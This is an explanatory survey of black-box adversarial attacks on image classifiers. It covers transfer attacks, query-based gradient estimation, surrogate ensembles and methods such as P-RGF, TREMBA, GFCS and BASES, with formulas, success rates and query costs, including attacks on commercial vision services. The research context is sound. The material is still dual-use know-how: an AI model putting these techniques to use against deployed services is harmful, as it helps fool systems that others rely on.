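# Black-box attacks that reweight a surrogate ensemble using a few queries to the target model

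## Attacking a classifier one cannot see inside: transfer and queries before 2019

An image classifier takes a picture, stored as a grid of numbers, and returns a label such as "bagel" or "sea lion", usually with a confidence score for each possible label. An adversarial example is a picture changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that the classifier mislabels it. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) described such pictures as indistinguishable from regular ones, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a simple, fast way to make them.

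That fast method needs the classifier's parameters. An outsider attacking a commercial service does not have them and can only send in pictures and read the answers. Attacks under this restriction are called black-box attacks. In one family of them, developed between 2019 and 2022, the attacker crafts the picture on several public models at once and uses a few answers from the hidden model to decide how much weight to give each one. These attacks draw on two older methods, each with a serious drawback.

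The victim is the hidden model under attack. A surrogate is a model whose parameters the attacker has, typically a public one trained for the same task, and the attacker uses it in place of the victim for computations. A query consists of sending one image to the victim and receiving its answer. The query budget is the maximum number of queries allowed per attacked image, and the success rate is the share of attacked images for which the attack reaches its goal within that budget.

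An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one label chosen in advance, which is much harder. Most of the experiments below use ImageNet, a large photo collection whose standard classifiers assign one of 1,000 labels, so 999 labels count as success for an untargeted attack and only one does for a targeted attack.

The perturbation limit, written ε, caps the change. Usually it applies to every pixel value separately: with values running from 0 to 255 and ε = 16, a common choice in this literature, no value may move by more than 16 in either direction. (A colour picture has three values at each point, and "pixel" below means one such value.)

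Target models also differ in how much of their output the attacker can see. The attacker sees confidence scores under score-based access but only the predicted label under label-only access. Some services fall between the two and return scores for the top few labels.

### One step of a gradient attack

Suppose first that the attacker holds the model. The attack needs a single number that measures how far the picture still is from fooling it, and the margin loss is a convenient one. For a targeted attack with target label t, and with z_j for the model's raw score for label j, Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, write it as

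$$L = \max\left(\max_{j \neq t} z_j - z_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

The inner part is the best competing score minus the target's score. The attack succeeds when this difference is negative, because the target label then has the highest score. The constant κ sets a floor on the loss. With κ = 0, the loss stops falling once the target's score matches the best competing score. A larger κ rewards a wider margin, which helps when the image must later fool a different model. For an untargeted attack, the loss is the true label's score minus the best other score, and a negative value again means success.

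The attacker then lowers this loss in small steps. The gradient gives, for every pixel, the slope of the loss: how much it rises if that pixel goes up by one unit. The projected gradient step looks only at the sign of each slope. It moves every pixel by the same fixed amount λ in the direction that lowers the loss, and then pulls back any pixel that has strayed outside the limit:

$$\delta_{\text{new}} = \Pi_\varepsilon\left(\delta - \lambda \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)\right)$$

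Here δ is the change made to the picture so far, and Π_ε is the projection that pulls it back. In a made-up example, the picture has three pixels, ε = 8, λ = 5, and the attacker has already taken one step.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 100 | 150 | 200 |
| Change so far | +5 | −5 | +5 |
| Slope of the loss | −0.20 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| Change after moving by 5 | +10 | −10 | 0 |
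| Change after projection | +8 | −8 | 0 |
| New value | 108 | 142 | 200 |

Pixel 1's slope is four times as steep as pixel 2's, yet both move by 5, overshoot, and come back to 8. Pixel 3 went up on the first step, but its slope has since changed sign, so it returns to where it began.

Suppose that before this step the model scored "cat" at 2.1 and the target label "dog" at 1.2, with every other label lower and κ = 1. The loss was then 0.9. The step changed the pixels by +3, −3 and −5. If the slopes stay constant over this short distance, the loss changes by −0.60 − 0.15 − 0.50 = −1.25. This brings it to −0.35, so the model now classifies the image as "dog".

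An outsider with score-based access can get everything in this procedure except the slopes. Services tend to return probabilities instead of raw scores, and *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) builds the margin from the logarithms of those probabilities. For the usual conversion from scores to probabilities, the difference between two logarithms equals the difference between the two raw scores, so an attacker who sees all the probabilities knows the victim's margin exactly. An attacker with label-only access knows only its sign. Neither has the slopes, and the two older families of attack differ in where they get them.

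### Borrowing the slopes: transfer attacks

A transfer attack builds an adversarial example entirely on a surrogate model, then sends it to the victim. The example has transferred if the victim also misclassifies it. Each attempt takes one query, which only checks whether the attack worked.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) ran the first large test of transfer between ImageNet models in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2017. They took five public networks (three ResNets of different sizes, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) and 100 images that all five classified correctly, attacked each network in turn, and tested the resulting images on the other four. The other networks misclassified 61% to 95% of the images from untargeted attacks, depending on the pair. Images from targeted attacks always fooled the network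 they were made on, but other networks assigned the target label to at most 4% of them. Allowing larger changes to the images did not improve targeted transfer.

Some attackers tried to get a better surrogate by training one on the victim's outputs, which required queries and worked mainly on small problems. Even on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, Chen and colleagues found that targeted adversarial examples made on such a surrogate fooled the victim 5% to 11% of the time, although the surrogate and victim had the same architecture.

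### Measuring the slopes: query attacks

The alternative is to leave surrogates aside and measure the victim's slopes directly. Raise one pixel by a tiny amount h, query the victim, lower the same pixel by h, query again, and divide the difference in loss by 2h:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

where e_i stands for "pixel i only". This is the method of finite differences, and it costs two queries per pixel. The three-pixel picture would need six queries for one step. In general a picture with D pixels needs 2D, and D is large for real photographs. Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet network, takes pictures of 299 × 299 points with three colour values each, so D = 268,203 and one full gradient costs 536,406 queries. An attack of ten steps would take more than five million. Shrinking the picture to 64 × 64 points still leaves 24,576 queries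 a step.

Chen and colleagues calculated these numbers and designed their attack to keep them lower. It measures and updates 128 pixels at a time, using 256 queries per round. It starts with a coarse 32 × 32 perturbation that it enlarges to full size, so it searches over 3,072 values instead of 268,203. On 150 ImageNet pictures, with 1,500 rounds each (up to 384,000 queries), the untargeted attack succeeded on 88.9%.

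One picture the attack failed on was of a bagel. The coarse grid seemed to contain no adversarial example for it, so a second attempt used a grid that grew finer during the search. This attempt also had a harder goal, which was to make the classifier label the picture "grand piano". It first succeeded in round 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. Without the gradual refinement, the same attack found nothing in 20,000 rounds. A smaller search space takes fewer queries to search but may not contain an adversarial example. This trade-off matters a great deal for the later attacks, whose search spaces are far smaller.

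A year later Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, dropped the pixel-by-pixel scheme. They added random noise to the whole picture and queried the model, then subtracted the same noise and queried again, and weighted each noise pattern by the difference between the two outputs. The average over a few dozen weighted patterns is a rough estimate of the gradient, which is often good enough because the projected step uses only the gradient's signs. Each estimate took 50 queries, where finite differences would have taken half a million. By their account, the attack needed two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient estimation, but they did not compare the two directly because the attacks measure the size of a perturbation differently.

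They ran targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with a limit of 0.05 of the pixel range (about 13 on the 0 to 255 scale), and repeated them with less and less information coming back:

| What the victim returns | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The results in the first two rows come from 1,000 images, and those in the last row from 100. When the victim model returns only a few of its scores, the target label is not among them at the start, so the attack begins with an image from the target class and shifts it towards the original image while keeping the target label ranked first. When the model returns only labels, the attack must also construct a score by adding random noise to the image many times and counting how often the target label remains. This repeated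 sampling explains most of the increase to millions of queries.

Ilyas and colleagues quote one commercial service at 2.40 US dollars per thousand queries, so the median attack costs about 28 dollars with full scores and about 6,500 with labels only. They also got Google's Cloud Vision service, which returned scores for only some labels, to label a picture of skiers as a dog, using a perturbation limit of 0.1. Detection is probably a bigger obstacle than cost, because eleven thousand near-copies of one photograph from a single customer are conspicuous.

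### Attacking several surrogates together

Query-based attacks were reliable but needed many queries to the target model. Transfer attacks needed none, but they rarely worked for targeted attacks. Liu and colleagues made the first real improvement to transfer by introducing what are now called ensemble attacks, which look for a single image that fools several surrogate models at once. They hypothesized that an image that is adversarial for many models is more likely to be adversarial for another.

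They tested it by holding out each of the five networks in turn as the victim and attacking the other four together. The three ResNets, when held out, gave the target label for 46%, 43% and 38% of the pictures, VGG-16 for 24%, and GoogLeNet for 11%. With a single surrogate, the figures had been 4% or less. Untargeted pictures transferred almost perfectly, and the held-out network classified at most 6% of them correctly.

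Family resemblance is the obvious explanation for the spread from 11% to 46%. Whenever a ResNet was the target, the ensemble contained two other ResNets, while VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had no similar models in theirs. However, the same study's untargeted tests with single surrogates showed no consistent advantage within a family. The images were also heavily altered, with a typical (root-mean-square) change of about 30 units out of 255, whereas a limit of 16 on the change to any pixel value would keep that figure at 16 or below. Later experiments often found lower transfer rates. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019), whose method starts a query search from transfer images that have failed, reports targeted transfer rates on ImageNet of 0.2% from the best single surrogate and 3.4% from an ensemble.

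Fooling four models may help fool a fifth because the regions of image space that different models assign to a given label overlap. Liu and colleagues plotted the area around one targeted ensemble image and found that the target regions of the four surrogates shared nearly the same centre. The held-out network also had a target region there, though a much smaller one. The gradients of the five networks were nearly orthogonal, however, so one network's gradient is almost no help in predicting another's. This suggests that a surrogate is more useful for locating a successful image than for choosing each step towards it, and that an image where four target regions overlap is more likely to fool the held-out network than an image inside only one. The evidence for this overlap is a few plots around a single photograph, so it is suggestive at best.

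The same paper also tested its attack on Clarifai, a commercial service that used its own list of labels and whose model and training data were unknown to the attackers. The researchers subjectively judged that Clarifai returned a label close to the target for 18% of the targeted images made on the ensemble, compared with 2% of those made on VGG-16 alone.

These figures are now out of date. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran more than a hundred transfer attacks under one protocol with a limit of 16. In their targeted tests with a single ResNet-50 surrogate, the methods that alter the picture before each gradient computation succeeded between 0.9% and 41.5% of the time against a vision transformer, a newer kind of network with a very different design. Against four of the five defences tested, eight of the nine methods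 succeeded less than 3% of the time, while the ninth succeeded at least 36% of the time. The fifth defence was much weaker, and seven of the nine methods got past it between 17.7% and 86.8% of the time.

Using an ensemble of surrogates still helps when the target is a transformer, a newer kind of model than the convolutional network. With a standard untargeted attack, Wang and colleagues fooled one vision transformer 14.5% of the time using examples crafted on ResNet-50 alone, and 32.2% of the time using examples crafted on four convolutional networks together. For Swin, another transformer, the rate rose from 28.1% to 65.3%.

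There are several ways to merge surrogates into one attack. Liu and colleagues averaged the models' probabilities, and others have averaged raw scores. The simplest is to add up the losses. With N surrogates f₁ to f_N and a weight vector w of N non-negative numbers that sum to 1,

$$L_{\text{ens}}(x, w) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, L(f_i(x), t)$$

The attacker runs the projected gradient step on this sum as he would on a single model. The method works for any model with a loss, including object detectors as well as image classifiers.

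Early ensemble attacks typically set all the weights equal, but because the step keeps only the sign of each slope, a modest change in w can reverse the direction in which a pixel moves. For example, two surrogates might have slopes of +0.3 and −0.2 at some pixel. Equal weights give 0.15 − 0.10 = +0.05, and the pixel goes down. Weights of 0.3 and 0.7 give 0.09 − 0.14 = −0.05, and it goes up. Surrogates whose gradients are nearly at right angles will have slopes of opposite sign at many pixels, so different weights yield visibly different perturbations from the same set of models. An attacker with 20 surrogates has 20 weights to adjust, compared with 268,203 numbers for finite differences, and Cai and colleagues use their queries to adjust those weights.

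## The first combinations of surrogates and queries, 2019 to 2022

An image that fools several surrogates but not the victim may still be closer to fooling the victim than the original photograph is. In 2019, Suya and colleagues tested three hypotheses about combining surrogates with queries: that these failed transfer images are better starting points for a query search than the original photographs, that training the surrogates on the victim's outputs during the search makes them more like the victim, and that the surrogates' gradients can guide the search. They found good evidence for the better starting points, mixed evidence for the retraining and none for the gradients. Yet over the next three years, other researchers reduced the number of queries much further, mostly by using surrogate gradients.

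### Starting from a failed transfer

Suya and colleagues' attack processes one photograph at a time. The attacker runs 100 projected gradient steps on all the surrogates together, with equal weights, and sends the result to the victim. If the victim returns the target label, the attack succeeds after one query. Otherwise, the attacker runs an ordinary query attack starting from the failed image. The perturbation limit is still measured from the original photograph. Before moving to the next photograph, the attacker can add the images from the search, with the victim's labels, to the surrogates' training data and retrain the surrogates. Below, "start-and-refine attack" means any attack that begins a pixel-space query search from an image crafted on surrogates.

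They used two existing methods for the query search. One was the noise-averaging attack of Ilyas and colleagues, usually called NES (for "natural evolution strategy"). The other was AutoZOOM, which also measures slopes along random directions but draws those directions in a compressed version of the picture. They used MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, as well as CIFAR10 and ImageNet. Each targeted attack aimed at the label to which the model gave the lowest probability, which should be the hardest to reach. On ImageNet the victim was a DenseNet and the surrogates were ResNet-50, VGG-16 and VGG-19.

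Each query count below is the total number of queries, including those used on photographs where the attack failed, divided by the number of successes. The last column leaves out photographs where the attack transferred on the first query.

| Dataset and query attack | Transferred at once | Cost from original → from surrogate image | Same, without direct transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, AutoZOOM | 62.8% | 1,610 → 282 | 3,248 → 770 |
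| CIFAR10, AutoZOOM | 63.6% | 1,203 → 276 | 2,143 → 781 |
| CIFAR10, NES | 63.6% | 1,091 → 340 | 1,632 → 934 |
| ImageNet, AutoZOOM | 3.4% | 44,354 → 30,089 | 45,166 → 31,174 |
| ImageNet, NES | 3.4% | 18,797 → 14,430 | 19,030 → 14,939 |

Some photographs now need only one query because the attack transfers directly, and the others need a shorter search because it starts from a better point. For CIFAR10 with AutoZOOM, a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that direct transfers alone would have reduced the number of queries from 1,203 to between 680 and 780. The better starting points account for the rest of the drop to 276. On ImageNet almost nothing transferred, so nearly all of the saving came from the starting points. It was much smaller, at 23% with NES and 32% with AutoZOOM.

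The ImageNet test used only 100 photographs, so 3.4%, an average over five runs, means three or four of them. The paper gives the query limit for ImageNet as 10,000 per photograph, which cannot be right, because NES succeeded on every photograph with an average of 18,797 queries.

### Hardened victims need hardened surrogates

These victims were ordinary models. Suya and colleagues also tested their attack on a well-known CIFAR10 model that had undergone adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples so that it learns to label them correctly. Because such a model is much harder to fool, they tried only an untargeted attack.

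With three normally trained surrogates, 10.1% of the images transferred, and the average number of queries per adversarial example, including direct transfers, fell by only 3.8% with AutoZOOM and 0.7% with NES. Excluding direct transfers, the NES average rose slightly, from 9,932 to 9,977 queries, so the images that failed to transfer were no better as starting points for NES than the original photographs. With two adversarially trained surrogates, 40.7% transferred, and the overall reduction in queries rose to 20.5% with AutoZOOM and 32.1% with NES. Against the normal CIFAR10 model, the normal surrogates did better, with a targeted transfer rate of 63.6% compared with 18.4% for the adversarially trained ones. The adversarially trained surrogates were also larger networks, but Suya and colleagues report that large normal networks did only slightly better than small ones in their ensembles,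 so size probably doesn't explain the difference. They think the two kinds of model rely on different features of the image, so a change that causes one kind to misclassify an image has little effect on the other.

Suya and colleagues tried all 31 combinations of the five surrogates, and none worked well against both victims. An attacker who does not know how the victim was trained might use all five, but attacks on that set transferred to the normal victim 63.5% of the time and to the hardened one 9.5% of the time, almost the same as with the three normal surrogates alone. They conjecture that normal models are easier to fool, so an attack on the summed loss makes most of its progress on them and little on the hardened ones.

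They suggested two remedies. The attacker could concentrate the attack on the hardened surrogates, or could try several ensembles on the victim for the first few images and keep whichever transferred best. The second remedy is already a crude search over the weight vector, in which each surrogate is either included at full weight or left out.

### Choosing which photographs to attack

Even with hardened surrogates, the AutoZOOM version of the attack succeeded on only 68.7% of images. Each failure used the full limit of 4,000 queries, and together the failures accounted for nearly nine-tenths of all queries. An attacker who needs some adversarial images, but does not care which photographs they come from, can avoid most of these wasted queries.

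Suya and colleagues proposed a two-phase attack. In the first phase, the attacker uses the surrogates to craft a candidate adversarial image from each photograph, then sends each candidate to the target model once. The attacker starts with the candidates that fooled the most surrogates in the fewest gradient steps, since a photograph that is easy to attack on the surrogates may also be easy to attack on the target. In the second phase, the attacker runs the query search on the photographs whose candidates failed, starting with those closest to success according to the scores the target returned in the first phase.

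Against the hardened CIFAR10 victim, with normal surrogates, this procedure found ten adversarial images among 1,000 photographs after an average of 20.4 queries. Taking the photographs in random order, and searching each one to the end before starting the next, took 24,054. Sending every candidate once in random order took 100.8 queries to reach ten successes, so postponing the long searches reduced the number of queries by a factor of more than 200. Ordering the candidates reduced it by another factor of five.

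On ImageNet, the ordering seems not to have helped in the first phase. The first success came after 28 queries, whereas a random order should reach one after 20 to 25 when three or four candidates in 100 transfer. The exhaustive approach took 15,046. Ten successes out of 100 photographs required the query search as well, and there the two-phase attacker needed 78,844 queries, compared with 285,855 for the exhaustive approach. The photographs varied greatly in difficulty. With NES, the easiest tenth of those that had not transferred needed 1,522 queries each, about a tenth of the overall average.

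The average number of queries over a fixed set of images, which papers usually report, therefore overstates how many an attacker needs when they can choose which images to attack. A limit on queries per image also does little to stop an attacker who sends one candidate made from each of many photographs.

### Learning from the victim's answers

Suya and colleagues tested whether the victim's labels could improve the surrogates. They kept the images that each query search passed through, along with the victim's labels for them, and periodically retrained the surrogates on this data. On MNIST, transfer to the normal victim rose from 60.6% to 77.9% after retraining on images from NES searches, and the full attack with AutoZOOM needed 194 queries per adversarial example instead of 282.

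On CIFAR10, retraining the surrogates made the attack worse. The transfer rate to the normal target model fell from 65.6% to 33.4% after retraining on images from NES, and to 8.6% after retraining on images from AutoZOOM. The number of queries for the full AutoZOOM attack rose from 276 to 459. Suya and colleagues did not try retraining on ImageNet because of the computation required. They suspect that a search produces many near-copies of the same photograph, which don't prepare a model well for different photographs.

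Ma, Chen and Yong (2020), in *Simulating Unknown Target Models for Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks*, got better results on CIFAR-10 by giving the substitute model an easier task. Their model, the Simulator, only has to predict the scores that the target model would give to slight variations of the one image under attack, rather than produce images that transfer.

The Simulator was trained on recorded queries and answers from an existing query attack against many known networks. For each recording, it was briefly adjusted to the early answers and then trained to predict the later ones. This is a form of meta-learning, which trains a model to adjust quickly to new cases. During a real attack, the attacker sends the first few rounds of queries to the victim and adjusts the Simulator to the answers. After that, the attacker sends the victim only one round in every m, also using those answers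 to readjust the Simulator, and the Simulator answers the rest.

The search still takes place in the full pixel space. Each real query gives the attacker both a slope measurement and a training example, and the attack needs fewer real queries because the Simulator handles the rest. Ma and colleagues report success rates similar to other leading attacks and a reduction in queries of "several orders of magnitude" compared with their baseline. A reduction that large is hard to reconcile with the method. If the search takes the same number of rounds, at least one in m queries goes to the victim, so the reduction relative to the same attack without a Simulator is at most a factor of m. A reduction by a factor of thousands would require a very large m, a much weaker baseline, or simulated outputs that somehow also shorten the search.

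### Why a nearly perpendicular gradient can still help

Suya and colleagues gave up on surrogate gradients after finding that they were poorly aligned with the victim's. They attacked the surrogates, stored the intermediate images, and computed the cosine similarity between the surrogates' gradients and the victim's at those images. Cosine similarity is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. On MNIST and CIFAR10 it was close to zero, as Liu and colleagues had already found on ImageNet. Suya and colleagues concluded that simply combining the two gradients would not work, but left open whether a more sophisticated method might.

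*Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) showed that a surrogate's gradient can help even when it is nearly perpendicular to the target's. The gradient an attacker can estimate from a few queries is nearly perpendicular too. If the attacker measures slopes along 50 random directions in Inception-v3's space of 268,203 pixel values, the resulting estimate has a cosine of only about 0.014 with the target's gradient. A surrogate gradient with a cosine of 0.02 is more accurate and requires no queries.

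Their method, P-RGF (for "prior-guided random gradient-free"), mixes the two sources. It measures the victim's slope along random directions, as a query attack does, but tilts every direction towards the surrogate's gradient:

$$u = \sqrt{\lambda}\, v + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\; r$$

Here v is the surrogate's gradient scaled to length 1, r is a random direction of length 1 at right angles to v, and λ sets how much the surrogate counts. Each query gives the victim's slope along one such direction, and the attacker combines q of them into a gradient estimate. The best λ depends on the cosine similarity α between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's, the number of pixel values D, and q. Cheng and colleagues derived a formula for it with two cut-off points:

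$$\lambda = 0 \;\text{ if }\; \alpha^2 \le \frac{1}{D+2q-2}, \qquad \lambda = 1 \;\text{ if }\; \alpha^2 \ge \frac{2q-1}{D+2q-2}$$

Between the two cut-offs, λ rises with α. Above the upper cut-off, the attacker does best to follow the surrogate's gradient and skip the q queries. The attacker does not know α but can estimate it with a few queries. One query gives the victim's slope along v, and ten more give a rough estimate of the length of the victim's gradient, which the attacker needs to update only every ten steps.

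With q = 50, the number Cheng and colleagues used, the cut-offs come out as follows.

| Pictures | Pixel values D | Ignore the surrogate if α is below | Use the surrogate alone if α is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.034 | 0.335 |
| CIFAR10 | 3,072 | 0.018 | 0.177 |
| ImageNet (Inception-v3) | 268,203 | 0.0019 | 0.019 |

A cosine of 0.05 counts as "close to zero" in all three rows. On MNIST it is barely useful, but on ImageNet it is more than twice the cosine an attacker needs to replace the 50 queries. Suya and colleagues made their own measurements on the two datasets with small images, where weak similarity between gradients helps least.

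Cheng and colleagues tested P-RGF with untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using ResNet-152 as the only surrogate. They capped the overall change to each image, at a root-mean-square change of about 8 units out of 255, instead of capping the change to each pixel value. Compared with untilted directions, P-RGF reduced the average number of queries per success from 1,309 to 745 on Inception-v3, from 749 to 331 on VGG-16 and from 673 to 265 on ResNet-50. Success rates stayed between 98% and 100%. With λ fixed at 0.5, the average on Inception-v3 was 1,119, so most of the benefit depended on adjusting λ during the attack. The surrogate's gradient was most useful in the early steps.

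Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*, later ran P-RGF on MNIST, where the table above predicts little benefit, and it did very badly. Against one network, it succeeded on 68.5% of images with an average of 16,135 queries, while plain NES succeeded on 97.9% with an average of 4,380. The formula predicts no gain in such a case, but not a loss, so something else must also have gone wrong, perhaps errors in the estimate of α.

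Huang and Zhang also ran targeted attacks on ImageNet, which Cheng and colleagues had not done. P-RGF needed fewer queries than NES on three of the four victim models (for example, 6,951 compared with 12,283 on VGG19) and more on the fourth. So the doubts of Suya and colleagues, who mostly ran targeted attacks, were better founded for those attacks than for untargeted ones.

### Searching in fewer directions

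Cheng and colleagues' analysis also explains why the size of the search space matters so much. Suppose the attacker only allows changes made up of d independent directions, and that those directions contain a share s of the victim's gradient (measured by squared length). If the attacker measures slopes along q random mixtures of them, then their theorem implies that the estimate recovers this share of the true gradient:

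$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{s\,q}{d+q-1}$$

For a search over all the pixels, s = 1 and d = 268,203, so 50 queries recover about 0.02% of the gradient. Reducing d raises this share as long as s shrinks proportionally less. Cheng and colleagues tried a 50 × 50 grid with three colours, which has 7,500 directions. By the formula, searching this grid is better than searching all the pixels if the grid contains more than about 3% of the gradient. It evidently did, because the average number of queries on Inception-v3 fell from 1,309 to 910 without a surrogate, and to 649 with one.

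Using only the surrogate's gradient is the extreme case, d = 1, where the share recovered is α² however many queries the attacker makes. A single direction is therefore very efficient at first, but the attacker needs other directions when it stops working.

The best search space would have few directions but still contain much of the victim's gradient. Huang and Zhang tried to learn such a space from surrogates. Their attack, TREMBA, uses an encoder that compresses a photograph into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and a decoder that turns the code into a perturbation that always stays within the limit. They trained the encoder and decoder together until the resulting perturbations fooled an ensemble of four surrogates (VGG16, ResNet18, SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet). To attack a victim, they start from the photograph's code and run NES on it instead of on the pixels, so each query tests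 one random variation of the code. According to the published list of layers, a 224 × 224 photograph has a code of 14 × 14 × 8 = 1,568 numbers, compared with 150,528 pixel values.

Their targeted attacks on ImageNet had to make the target model classify every photograph as a "tench", a kind of fish, while changing each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. The average query counts below include a penalty for attacks that failed more often than the best one.

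| Attack | VGG19 | ResNet34 | DenseNet121 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES from the original photograph | 12,283 | 14,418 | 12,538 | 10,276 |
| NES from an image made on the surrogates | 6,854 | 8,737 | 8,627 | 9,375 |
| P-RGF from an image made on the surrogates | 2,262 | 6,309 | 7,263 | 10,048 |
| TREMBA | 853 | 1,206 | 1,124 | 1,210 |

The second row is a start-and-refine attack, and its savings of 9% to 44% are in line with the 23% that Suya and colleagues found with NES. TREMBA saves about 90%. In a test on Google's Cloud Vision service, it changed the top label for nine of ten images, using only about 8 queries per image. The sample was tiny, though, and any new top label counted as a success, even one that was still a fair description of the picture.

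These savings require training before the attack. Huang and Zhang trained their generators on 49,000 photographs, with 500 passes through the data. A targeted attack needs a separate generator for each target label.

A small code is not enough by itself. AutoZOOM also searches a compressed code, but its network was trained only to reproduce ordinary pictures, without any information from surrogates. When Huang and Zhang shrank that code to 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 numbers, about a third the size of TREMBA's, AutoZOOM's untargeted success rate dropped from around 95% to between 64% and 72%, and the number of queries it used rose from about 4,000 or 5,000 to between 16,000 and 20,000. In terms of the formula, d fell but s fell further, though the formula applies only loosely to a code that a network decodes, because it assumes straight-line directions. Chen and colleagues had the same problem with their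 picture of a bagel.

### Directions taken directly from surrogates

In *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) found a small search space that needs no extra training. A classifier with 1,000 labels produces 1,000 scores, each with its own gradient. A tiny change to the picture at right angles to all 1,000 gradients leaves every score as it was. So for tiny changes, at most 1,000 of the 268,203 independent directions in Inception-v3's input affect its output. The attacker would need many queries to find these directions for the victim, but can compute them for a surrogate and hope that they are similar.

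The method, output diversified sampling (ODS), draws a random number between −1 and 1 for each label, multiplies the surrogate's scores by these numbers, adds up the results and takes the gradient of the total. These numbers apply to the labels of a single surrogate and are unrelated to the weight vector w. The attacker moves the picture a fixed distance in the resulting direction and queries the victim. If the victim's loss has improved, the attacker keeps the change, and otherwise tries the opposite direction. This accept-or-reject search comes from an earlier attack called SimBA (Simple Black-box Attack), which took its directions from a fixed list of wave patterns.

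On a ResNet50 victim with four surrogates, replacing the wave patterns with ODS directions cut the average number of queries by a factor of two to three, for both untargeted and targeted attacks. To check that the directions transfer, Tashiro and colleagues computed ODS steps on VGG19 and found that they spread the victim's outputs about ten times as widely as random noise did. Surrogates with random parameters had no such effect, so the useful directions come from what the surrogate learns in training. ODS also helped in label-only attacks, where it reduced the median size of the change needed by a factor of three compared with two leading methods.

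Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy*, went back to the surrogate's own loss gradient and kept ODS only as a backup. They called the attack GFCS, for "Gradient First, Coimage Second", where the coimage is the space of at most 1,000 directions that ODS samples. One step of their untargeted attack goes as follows:

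1. Look up the victim's two highest-scoring labels. The aim is to make the second overtake the first.
2. Pick a surrogate at random and compute the gradient of the gap between those two labels on it.
3. Move the picture a fixed distance along that gradient and query the victim. If the gap has not narrowed, try the opposite direction.
4. If neither direction works, repeat with another surrogate. Once every surrogate has failed, try random ODS directions until one works.
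5. After any successful step, go back to the gradients with all the surrogates available again.

When a surrogate gradient doesn't help, the attacker loses only two queries, because the image is left unchanged. This is a large part of why surrogate gradients can work in practice even though they are nearly perpendicular to the victim's. Lord and colleagues also argue that researchers, including those who built attacks on surrogate gradients, had generally overestimated how often those gradients fail.

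They compared the attacks on 2,000 photographs per victim, again untargeted and under the same kind of limit as Cheng and colleagues. With ResNet-152 as the only surrogate, the median numbers of queries were:

| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-RGF, original settings | 128 | 62 | 282 |
| P-RGF, adjusted settings | 48 | 16 | 90 |
| SimBA with ODS, original step length | 117 | 91.5 | 275 |
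| SimBA with ODS, step ten times as long | 15 | 11 | 36 |
| GFCS | 6 | 4 | 18 |

All of these attacks succeeded on at least 95% of the photographs, and GFCS on at least 98.6%. Some searches were very long, which raises an average more than a median, so the medians for P-RGF are lower than the averages that Cheng and colleagues reported.

Much of the apparent progress between 2019 and 2022 came from settings, as the table shows. A longer step cut the number of queries the ODS attack needed by a factor of about eight with no change to its search space. This is a larger gain than the factor of two to three that ODS achieved over the wave patterns in the original paper. In later comparisons too, a new attack can look much better than an old one simply because nobody has retuned the old one. The limit for VGG-16 allows a total change of about 12 units, and GFCS moves 2 units at a time, so six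 steps in a straight line cover the whole distance. An attack that succeeds in six queries has taken large steps in roughly the right direction and checked each one.

Lord and colleagues also tested whether the attacker needs a surrogate during the attack. They collected adversarial directions from many pictures, extracted the most common patterns and used these as a fixed list for SimBA. This list did no better than the wave patterns, and GFCS was far more efficient than either. The surrogate seems to help because it supplies directions for the picture under attack, and new ones after each step.

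The targeted GFCS attacks, run on 1,000 photographs with four surrogates, partly support the earlier pessimism about gradients. Loss gradients alone were enough for a large minority of the photographs, but more than half needed the ODS backup. GFCS still took far fewer queries than ODS directions alone.

Using several surrogates helped considerably. When Lord and colleagues removed the backup so that the attack used only loss gradients, a single surrogate gave success rates of 59% on VGG-16, 76% on ResNet-50 and 38% on Inception-v3, while four different surrogates gave 99%, 97% and 80%. For the full attack on Inception-v3, using four surrogates cut the median number of queries from 18 to 9. Presumably, when one surrogate's gradient fails at some point, another's often works. But GFCS picks surrogates at random and returns them all to the pool after each successful step, so it keeps no record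 of which ones have worked best against this victim.

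## Searching over ensemble weights: the 2022 method step by step

In the same year as GFCS, Cai and colleagues published BASES ("Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search"). Unlike GFCS, it keeps a running record, the weight vector w, of how much to rely on each surrogate for the photograph under attack.

*BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, groups BASES with P-RGF because both combine surrogates with queries. In P-RGF, the attacker uses the queries to estimate the target model's gradient and changes the pixels accordingly. A BASES attacker instead uses each answer to change one surrogate's weight and then crafts the next image on the reweighted ensemble, so the answers affect the pixels only through the weights.

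### Two problems, one inside the other

Suppose the attacker has settled on some weights. The inner problem is to find the image that does best on the weighted sum of the surrogates' losses:

$$x^*(w) = \arg\min_{x} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, L(f_i(x), t)$$

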